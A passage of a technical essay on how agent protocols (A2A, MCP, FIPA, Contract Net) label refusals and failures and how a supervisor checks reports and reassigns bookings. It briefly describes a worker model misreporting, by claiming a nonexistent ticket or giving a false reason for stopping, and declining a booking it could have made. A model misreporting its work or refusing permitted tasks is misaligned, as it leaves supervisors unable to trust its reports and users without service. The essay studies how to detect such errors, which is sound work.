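2. If the run raises an exception, meaning that the program reports an error, the wrapper marks the task as failed.
3. Otherwise, it stores the agent's output as an artifact named "result" and marks the task as completed.

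Suppose the worker agent's policy forbids first-class travel, and the model declines a first-class booking in a sentence. Writing a sentence doesn't raise an exception, so the supervisor would receive something like this shortened reconstruction from the code:

```json
{ "id": "t-95",
  "status": { "state": "completed" },
  "artifacts": [ {
    "name": "result",
    "parts": [ { "kind": "text",
      "text": "I'm sorry, but I can't book first-class travel." } ] } ] }
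```

The library's list of states includes `rejected`, but this wrapper never uses it. A supervisor that reads only the state would record a ticket, and one that also checks for an artifact would find the apology stored as the result.

Other kits use similar rules. Strands Agents' *strands.multiagent.a2a.executor* documents one kit's wrapper, and ChangeCrab's *Commit* (2025) records the rules of an adapter for agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK).

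| Kit | Failed | Input-required | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | The run raises an exception | Never | The run returns an output |
| Strands Agents | The agent raises an exception | The agent returns with an interrupt | Presumably, any other return |
| ADK adapter | A model response has an error code | The model calls a long-running tool | Everything else |

None of these rules leads to the rejected state. Aion's *events reference* shows that its software also reports an ADK agent as completed when the agent finishes, even if it produced no text. Aion sends any text with a working status, then sends the completed status separately. A supervisor that missed the first update could therefore see "completed" without the sentence declining the job.

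An MCP tool server that passes requests to a language model can have the same problem. The official TypeScript SDK turns exceptions into tool errors, but if the tool's code returns the model's apology as a result, nothing marks it as an error. The current rule counts tool errors as completed, but the supervisor can still identify them by checking the `isError` field. In this case, that field would be absent or false.

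These defaults have some justification. A wrapper can detect an exception without interpreting the model's text, and for some tasks a negative sentence is a proper result. If the supervisor asks whether any seats are left, "No" completes the task. The same code handles questions and bookings, so it can't treat every apology as a refusal.

The labels can mislead in other ways. Under the ADK adapter's rules, one model response with an error code seems enough to mark the task as failed, even if the agent had already bought the ticket. Strands Agents marks a task as canceled while the agent may still be finishing its current model call. When the Pydantic AI wrapper marks a task as failed, it adds no message explaining why.

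### Letting the model choose the label

A developer can ask the model to fill in a form with an `outcome` field, and use that field to set the state. In a sample worker on PyPI, the index of Python packages, the developer's own code writes `state='completed'`, so it could just as easily choose another state:

```
if answer.outcome == "declined":
    state = "rejected"
elif answer.outcome == "attempt_failed":
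    state = "failed"
elif answer.outcome == "booked":
    state = "completed"
```

This would correctly label the first-class refusal, provided the model fills in the form correctly. The model could still report a ticket that doesn't exist, give the wrong reason for stopping, or decline a booking it could have made.

The surrounding code can catch some of these errors. It can mark a booking as completed only if the railway's tool returned a ticket number, and copy the tool's error message instead of relying on the model's paraphrase. It can also check a message that no booking tool is available against the list of tools it gave the model. A refusal based on a misread policy is harder to catch, because the model may not have called any tool and the code may be unable to interpret the policy.

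The rules of these kits show how a wrapper would label a refusal, but not how often models decline in prose or misreport what happened. To measure that, a tester would need to know each task's true outcome and compare it with both the model's text and the task's state. A tester who checked only the text would count the first-class refusal as honest, while one who checked only the state would count it as a false claim of success.

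A developer could run such a test with a simulated railway and bank:

| Planted situation | Expected A2A state |
|---|---|
| The railway sells the ticket | Completed |
| The agent's policy forbids the trip | Rejected |
| The bank declines the payment after the agent reserves a seat | Failed |
| The account's owner has to approve the charge | Auth-required |

The developer should repeat each case, since a language model may respond differently each time, and rerun the test after changing the model. The test would give A2A a practical form of the conformance test that FIPA lacked, because it compares an agent's labels with outcomes rather than with the agent's beliefs. An agent that passed could still report incorrectly in situations the developer hadn't set up.

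### Checking artifacts and logs

Once a real task has ended, the supervisor can inspect its artifacts. In the Pydantic AI wrapper, every output becomes an artifact, so the supervisor has to read the contents. A ticket number is better evidence than a sentence claiming success, but a model can invent a number. A2A artifacts are immutable, but their contents may still be false. The supervisor should therefore check the number with the railway, if the railway allows it.

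Confirming that something didn't happen is harder than confirming that it did. If the worker agent reports that it bought no ticket, the supervisor might search the railway's records under the traveller's name. An empty result wouldn't rule out a ticket from another railway or a payment still in progress.

Logs of tool calls could show whether the worker agent reserved a seat or contacted the bank, but the Pydantic AI wrapper treats these calls as internal to the agent and leaves them out of the task's history. It includes any reasoning text that the model returns, marked as "thinking". The supervisor may therefore receive the model's account of what it was doing without the calls that would confirm it. Pydantic says agents can keep tool calls in a separate store, so the supervisor would need the operator's permission to see them.

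Even a complete log comes from the worker agent's side. If the surrounding code writes the log automatically, the model has less chance to misreport its calls, but a dishonest operator could still edit the file. A log can also show that the agent called only the timetable tool before it declined the booking, but not why it declined.

The supervisor may also have to pass an unverified report to another agent. FIPA distinguishes two ways to relay a message. In strong proxying, the relaying agent must believe the content. In weak proxying, it reports only that the original sender intended to convey it. A supervisor that hasn't checked with the bank should use weak proxying and write "the booking agent reports that the bank declined the payment".

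## What a supervisor needs in order to reassign the work

After a supervisor decides how much to trust a refusal or failure message, it still has to get the traveller a ticket. It can retry, supply what the worker agent lacked, try another worker agent, change the task or ask a person. The choice depends on the answers to five questions about what the worker agent has done, what stopped it and what work remains.

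FIPA ACL, A2A and MCP guarantee little of the information a supervisor needs to reassign work. The Contract Net protocol, published in 1980, gave the supervisor more help than any of them in deciding whether to wait.

### The Contract Net protocol

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, describes a network of computers that share out work by competitive bidding. In his example, the network tracks vehicles with sensors. The computer that hands out a task is the manager, which corresponds to the supervisor:

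1. The manager announces the task, the conditions that bidders must meet and a deadline.
2. Idle computers that meet the conditions can send a bid.
3. The manager awards the contract to one or more bidders.
4. Each contractor does the work and sends the manager interim or final reports.

A computer that doesn't want the task normally stays silent. A manager that receives no bids therefore can't tell whether the others are busy, unable or uninterested. Smith lets it announce the task again and ask for an immediate answer:

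| Answer | Meaning | What the manager can do if every answer is the same |
|---|---|---|
| BUSY | The computer meets the conditions but is occupied | Wait and announce the task again |
| INELIGIBLE | It doesn't meet the conditions | Loosen the conditions |
| LOW RANKING | It prefers other tasks | Wait for those tasks to finish |

These labels distinguish a worker that can't do a task from one that would rather not, which A2A's rejected state doesn't do. They also indicate whether waiting might help. They apply to any kind of task because they describe the bidder's situation rather than the details of the work.

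In Smith's protocol, a manager that has already chosen a computer can award it the contract directly. That computer can refuse and give a reason, such as NO TEMPLATE if it doesn't recognize this type of task. By default, the manager then reassigns the task by announcing it to everyone.

A contractor that won the task by bidding can't refuse it, because bids are binding. Smith's protocol also has no message for reporting failure. He expects the manager to detect that a contractor has failed, announce the contract again and award it to another computer. The duplicated work this can cause is harmless in a sensor network, where two computers can analyse the same signal, but two agents that book the same trip cost the traveller money.

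### FIPA's version of the Contract Net

FIPA adds more messages to Smith's protocol. The manager sends a call for proposals (`cfp`), and each agent should answer with `propose` or `refuse`. The manager sends `accept-proposal` to the agents it chooses and `reject-proposal` to the others. A chosen agent is committed to the task, and ends the exchange with `inform` if it succeeds or `failure` if it doesn't.

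An agent that declines to bid does the supervisor little harm, because it has taken on no work and the supervisor may already have proposals from other agents. An agent that fails after the award does more harm, because it may have a seat on hold and the rejected bidders may since have sold the seats they offered.

FIPA doesn't specify what the manager should do after a `failure`. The exchange ends there, and FIPA explicitly leaves abnormal endings outside the protocol. JADE's *ContractNetInitiator*, a ready-made manager for FIPA agents, passes the message to `handleFailure()`, a method the developer can fill in. FIPA added a label that Smith's protocol lacked, but dropped his default of announcing the task again.

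In an iterated version of the protocol, the manager can revise its call between rounds, for example by raising the price limit, but only before it accepts a proposal. If every agent refuses, the process ends, and the manager has to start a new one to offer better terms.

### What a failed task leaves behind

An unsuccessful booking can leave several things that matter to the next attempt:

- Partial results, such as a list of fares.
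- A history of what the worker agent tried, such as the two cards that the bank declined.
- Side effects, which are changes outside the agents, such as a charge or a confirmation email.
- Locks, which are side effects that keep others out, such as a seat on hold.

A lock left by a failed worker agent can mislead the supervisor. Suppose the first worker agent has locked the last seat on a train when its payment fails. A second worker agent will find the train full and truthfully report that there are no seats, although the traveller could have had the locked one.

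The protocols have places for some of this information:

| What remains | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Partial results | Artifacts | The tool's result or the error object |
| History | The `history` field, as far as the agent keeps it | No field |
| Side effects and locks | No dedicated field; text or metadata by agreement | No dedicated field; text or structured data by agreement |
| A link to the earlier task | `contextId` and `referenceTaskIds` | No field; a handle if the server returns one |

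A FIPA agent has to put all of this in the reason or send it in separate messages. Smith's interim reports have a slot for results, so a manager that requests these reports still has the partial results if the contractor crashes.

An A2A worker agent can send an artifact in pieces and mark the last one, but the stored artifact has no field showing whether it is complete. If the agent fails halfway through a list of fares, a supervisor that fetches the task later may not detect that the cheapest ones are missing.

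MCP's Tasks extension, which grew out of Bansal and Chang's proposal, has no field for partial results while a task is working, and doesn't support progress notifications for tasks. If the task ends as cancelled, the optional status message is the only place where the server can describe the remaining work.

A2A's links help only if the supervisor returns to the same worker agent. A different agent has no record of the first agent's tasks, so it can't look up the IDs in `referenceTaskIds`. Copying the old `contextId` can cause an error, because Google requires an agent to reject a request whose context identifier it can't accept. The supervisor should start a new conversation with the second agent and copy any useful artifacts into its first message. If both agents produce a list of fares, the supervisor has to track which is newer, since A2A leaves version tracking to the client.

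The first agent may lose its own record too. According to Ghumare, A2A's default task store keeps tasks only in memory. A worker agent that crashes and restarts may no longer have the reservation number it needs to release the seat.

### How reassignment can buy two tickets

Double execution, where the same job is done twice, can occur because the first worker agent was slow but still running, or because it reported a failure even though the payment had gone through. The supervisor can also cause it by starting a replacement booking for every "failed" notification, since A2A may deliver the same notification more than once.

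One protection is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Releasing seat 41 is naturally idempotent, because the seat is free after the first request and stays free after the second. Buying a ticket is idempotent only if the request includes a key that lets the seller recognise a repeat.

In A2A, the message identifier can serve as this key, but agents don't have to check it. Datalite's *A2A Agent Task*, the documentation for a business process engine, therefore requires a test before the engine may use an agent. The engine sends a message twice, with the same identifiers and content, and checks that the second copy doesn't start new work. An agent has to pass even if its description already lists repeats as safe.

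This test covers only a retry with the same worker agent, because a second agent has never seen the first message and can't recognise a repeat. The protection has to come from a system both agents use. For example, the supervisor could create one key for the trip and ask every worker agent to pass it to the bank, which would refuse to charge twice for the same key. The account's owner could also issue a payment token that works only once. Both methods need the bank's support, and the first fails if an agent replaces the key with its own.

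The other protection is a compensating action, which offsets a step that has already happened. Releasing a seat compensates for reserving it, and a refund compensates for a purchase. Compensation is often incomplete, since the railway may keep a fee and nobody can unsend an email. It can also fail, so it should be idempotent too, so that the supervisor can safely request it again.

None of the three protocols has a message type for compensation, so the supervisor has to send "release seat 41" as a new task, usually to the agent that reserved the seat. If the train is nearly full, it should do this before another agent starts looking. If it plans to retry with the same agent, it should keep the reservation.

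### The five questions applied to the six bookings

The table below shows how well each reply answers the supervisor's questions. G means the message type guarantees an answer if the worker agent follows the protocol and tells the truth. O means the worker agent can answer in an optional field or free text. A dash means the supervisor gets no answer. FIPA's reason counts as optional because it can simply be `true`.

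| Problem | Protocol and reply | Anything done? | Where is the obstacle? | Is it temporary? | What would remove it? | What remains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No booking tool | FIPA: `refuse` | G | O | O | O | G |
| | A2A: rejected | O | O | O | O | O |
| | MCP: invalid params | O | O | O | O | O |
| Policy forbids it | FIPA: `refuse` | G | O | O | O | G |
| | A2A: rejected | O | O | O | O | O |
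| | MCP: `isError` | O | O | O | O | O |
| Unknown price format | FIPA: `not-understood` | G | O | O | O | G |
| | A2A: validation error | G | G | O | O | G |
| | MCP: `isError` | O | O | O | O | O |
| No permission to charge | FIPA: `refuse` | G | O | O | O | G |
| | A2A: auth-required | O | G | O | G | O |
| | MCP: `input_required` | O | G | O | G | O |
| Payment fails after the seat is reserved | FIPA: `failure` | G | O | O | O | O |
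| | A2A: failed | O | O | O | O | O |
| | MCP: `isError` | O | O | O | O | O |
| No answer | FIPA: silence | – | – | – | – | – |
| | A2A: silence, but a task record | O | – | – | – | O |
| | MCP: silence, but a task record | O | – | – | – | O |

The FIPA entries apply if `refuse` is the first reply, the designer counts the policy as a precondition, and agents follow the plain-language description of `not-understood`. A `failure` message guarantees only that the agent tried to make the booking and did not complete all of it.

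The A2A validation error should reach the supervisor early, which is useful, because Google requires servers to validate all input parameters before processing a request. This applies to the price limit only if the worker agent treats it as a parameter. An agent that reads the limit from ordinary text may not discover the problem until after it has started work.

The message type guarantees an answer in only 16 of the 90 cells. Nine of these are FIPA's, and nearly all nine concern whether work has begun or whether anything remains. MCP guarantees an answer only when it pauses a task, and A2A does so for pauses and malformed requests. No reply in the table guarantees an answer about whether the obstacle is temporary. Smith's BUSY comes closer, and a modern protocol could easily add it.

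The missing answers change what the supervisor should do:

| Problem | Best choice from the label alone | Best choice with a full and true reason |
|---|---|---|
| No booking tool | Try another worker agent, after checking what the first one did | Try another worker agent |
| Policy forbids it | Try one other worker agent, then ask a person | Operator's policy: try another worker agent. Employer's policy: change the task or ask for an exception |
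| Unknown price format | Reword the request, if the label shows that the request was the problem | Correct the format and retry with the same agent |
| No permission to charge | After a refusal, probably try another worker agent, which would hit the same obstacle | Supply the approval and let the same agent continue |
| Payment fails after the seat is reserved | Ask the worker agent what it reserved and charged | Bank outage: wait and retry with the same agent. Blocked card: supply another account |
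| No answer | Check with the railway and the bank, and ask a person if they can't settle it | No reason is available |

The reason matters most for the failed payment, because the agent with the seat on hold is often the best one to try again. A supervisor that replaced the agent after every failure would give up the seat and might be unable to get another. The reason matters least for the missing tool, because moving on to another agent is sensible anyway.

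### What current frameworks do after a failure

Most documented handlers act on failed tool calls inside one agent. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes several. A plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit retries a failed tool up to three times and asks the model to reflect on the error. LangChain has add-ons for handling tool errors and retrying. OpenAI's Agents SDK turns an exception into a message for the model, and Claude Code lets a developer's script add context after a failure. None of these, as described, gives the work to a different agent. Their survey, from October 2026, also found no controlled evaluation of the handlers.

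*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a more selective handler. The handler matches the text of an error to one of six categories, such as a permission error, a rate limit or a timeout, and inserts advice for that category into the conversation just before the model's next turn. Without the advice, the model often apologised instead of trying to recover. After three failed attempts to recover from the same error, the agent moves on or asks the user for help.

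This handler gets its categories by matching text, so it has to infer what a typed reason could have specified. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) calls the result of a wrong inference the "recovery-mismatch problem."

Retrying can help after a brief timeout, but not when the agent is working from outdated information. The paper recommends choosing a response based on the likely cause, the current state of the work and a fixed budget for recovery, then checking whether it worked.

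Among A2A frameworks, AG2 at least distinguishes rejected tasks from failed ones, but it leaves the developer to decide whether to retry the task, send it to another agent or ask someone.

### Experiments on recovery

No experiment described here isolates the effect of a structured reason on reassignment. Several measure a closely related outcome, usually whether a single agent recovers from a failed tool call.

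The most detailed evidence on reasons comes from Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. They took tasks from a standard tool-calling benchmark, made one call fail, and continued from the same point with different error texts. They tested five OpenAI models on 168 scenarios, for a total of 15,120 trials. These are average recovery rates for some of the failures:

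| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a correct next step, in the better of two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Expired credentials | 61% | 82% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 88% |

The error text made almost no difference when the mistake was in the agent's own call, because the agent could see what it had sent. The text mattered much more when the obstacle was outside the call, as it is in most of the train bookings.

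The rate-limit result shows that knowing the true reason for a failure can lead an agent to make a worse choice. Agents that knew only that the call had failed often retried, while those that knew about the limit usually stopped. Retrying was the right choice in the experiment because a repeated call succeeded at once, but with a real rate limit, stopping might have been more sensible.

The wording of the next step also mattered. Agents recovered 6% of the time when told "Wait before retrying" and 88% of the time when the text named the call to repeat. They had no clock, so they couldn't follow the instruction to wait. For expired credentials, suggesting a terminal command cut recovery from 82% to 45%, because the agents had no terminal. Recovery for GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model in the test, fell from 75% to 6%. It mostly left the repair to the user, even though it had a login tool.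 A worker agent should therefore suggest a step that the supervisor can take, but it often can't see what the supervisor can do.

Woo and colleagues varied how the error reached the model. Their software classified each error from its wording and added advice in a new turn of the conversation. On a benchmark called ToolMaze, this method raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It had no measurable benefit on a second benchmark. A program that was told the exact type of fault, instead of inferring it, did better still. This is some evidence that typed reasons help, though again it concerns what one agent does after an error.

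Woo and colleagues review earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, a model repaired 36 of 50 tasks when feedback listed the permitted alternatives, up from 14. In another, on database queries, raw error messages worked about as well as more structured feedback. An audit of MCP servers found that typed fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a repair.

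*OrchestraBench* (2026) is closer to a supervisor's problem because it follows a failure through a chain of dependent steps. It planted five kinds of failure in arithmetic tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model always recovered from a broken tool by doing the arithmetic itself. It succeeded in 30% of runs when the instructions were ambiguous, and never when the problem was corrupted context, conflicting results from other agents or a step taken too early. Recovery from the broken tool fell to 70% when the same structure was presented as a loan application. The comparison doesn't test reasons, but it suggests that a supervisor has more trouble with problems that nobody reports than with explicit failures.

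To test reassignment directly, an experimenter could give a supervisor several worker agents, cause the same failures in each condition, and vary whether the workers report them with a bare label, a free-text reason, or typed fields containing the same information as the text. The experimenter should count duplicate tickets and abandoned seats as well as completed bookings. Otherwise, a supervisor that immediately tries every agent could look like the best.

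### Can a capable model infer what is missing?

A capable supervising model may be able to infer part of what an error message omits from the request, the task record, the worker agent's public description and its knowledge of how bookings usually go wrong. Xu and Wu's results support this for some failures. Agents given only the message "Operation failed" fixed a wrong unit or format in 83% of trials and a missing resource in 98%. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on business software, agents with documentation recovered from 54.8% of errors that arose while running a call. Documentation also raised recovery from wrong parameters by 21.3 percentage points.

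These successes depend on evidence that the agent can see. When a permission was missing, Xu and Wu's agents never recovered if they were given only the generic notice, or even the cause alone. They had the login tool that would have solved the problem, but nothing in the text pointed to it. A better model might have tried logging in again, but it still couldn't have worked out whether an account's owner would approve a charge.

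Side effects are even harder to infer. Suppose one worker agent fails before contacting the railway, another fails after reserving a seat, and both send only "Payment could not be completed". As with a silent worker agent, the supervisor can't tell the two cases apart without other evidence, however capable it is. It might infer that a seat is probably on hold, but it still wouldn't have the reservation number.

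A capable model can look for more evidence by asking the worker agent what it reserved, searching the railway's records or checking the account for a charge. This is an advantage over a fixed retry loop, and for a cheap, reversible task it may be enough. But it works only if the evidence is available, and a worker agent that has crashed or lost its records can't provide it. The supervisor also can't safely book again to find out whether the first booking went through.

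For a task that costs money, it is safer for the worker agent to record each hold and charge as it happens, in storage that survives a crash. If a booking fails, the supervisor can often work out why, but it needs the recorded reservation number to release the held seat.
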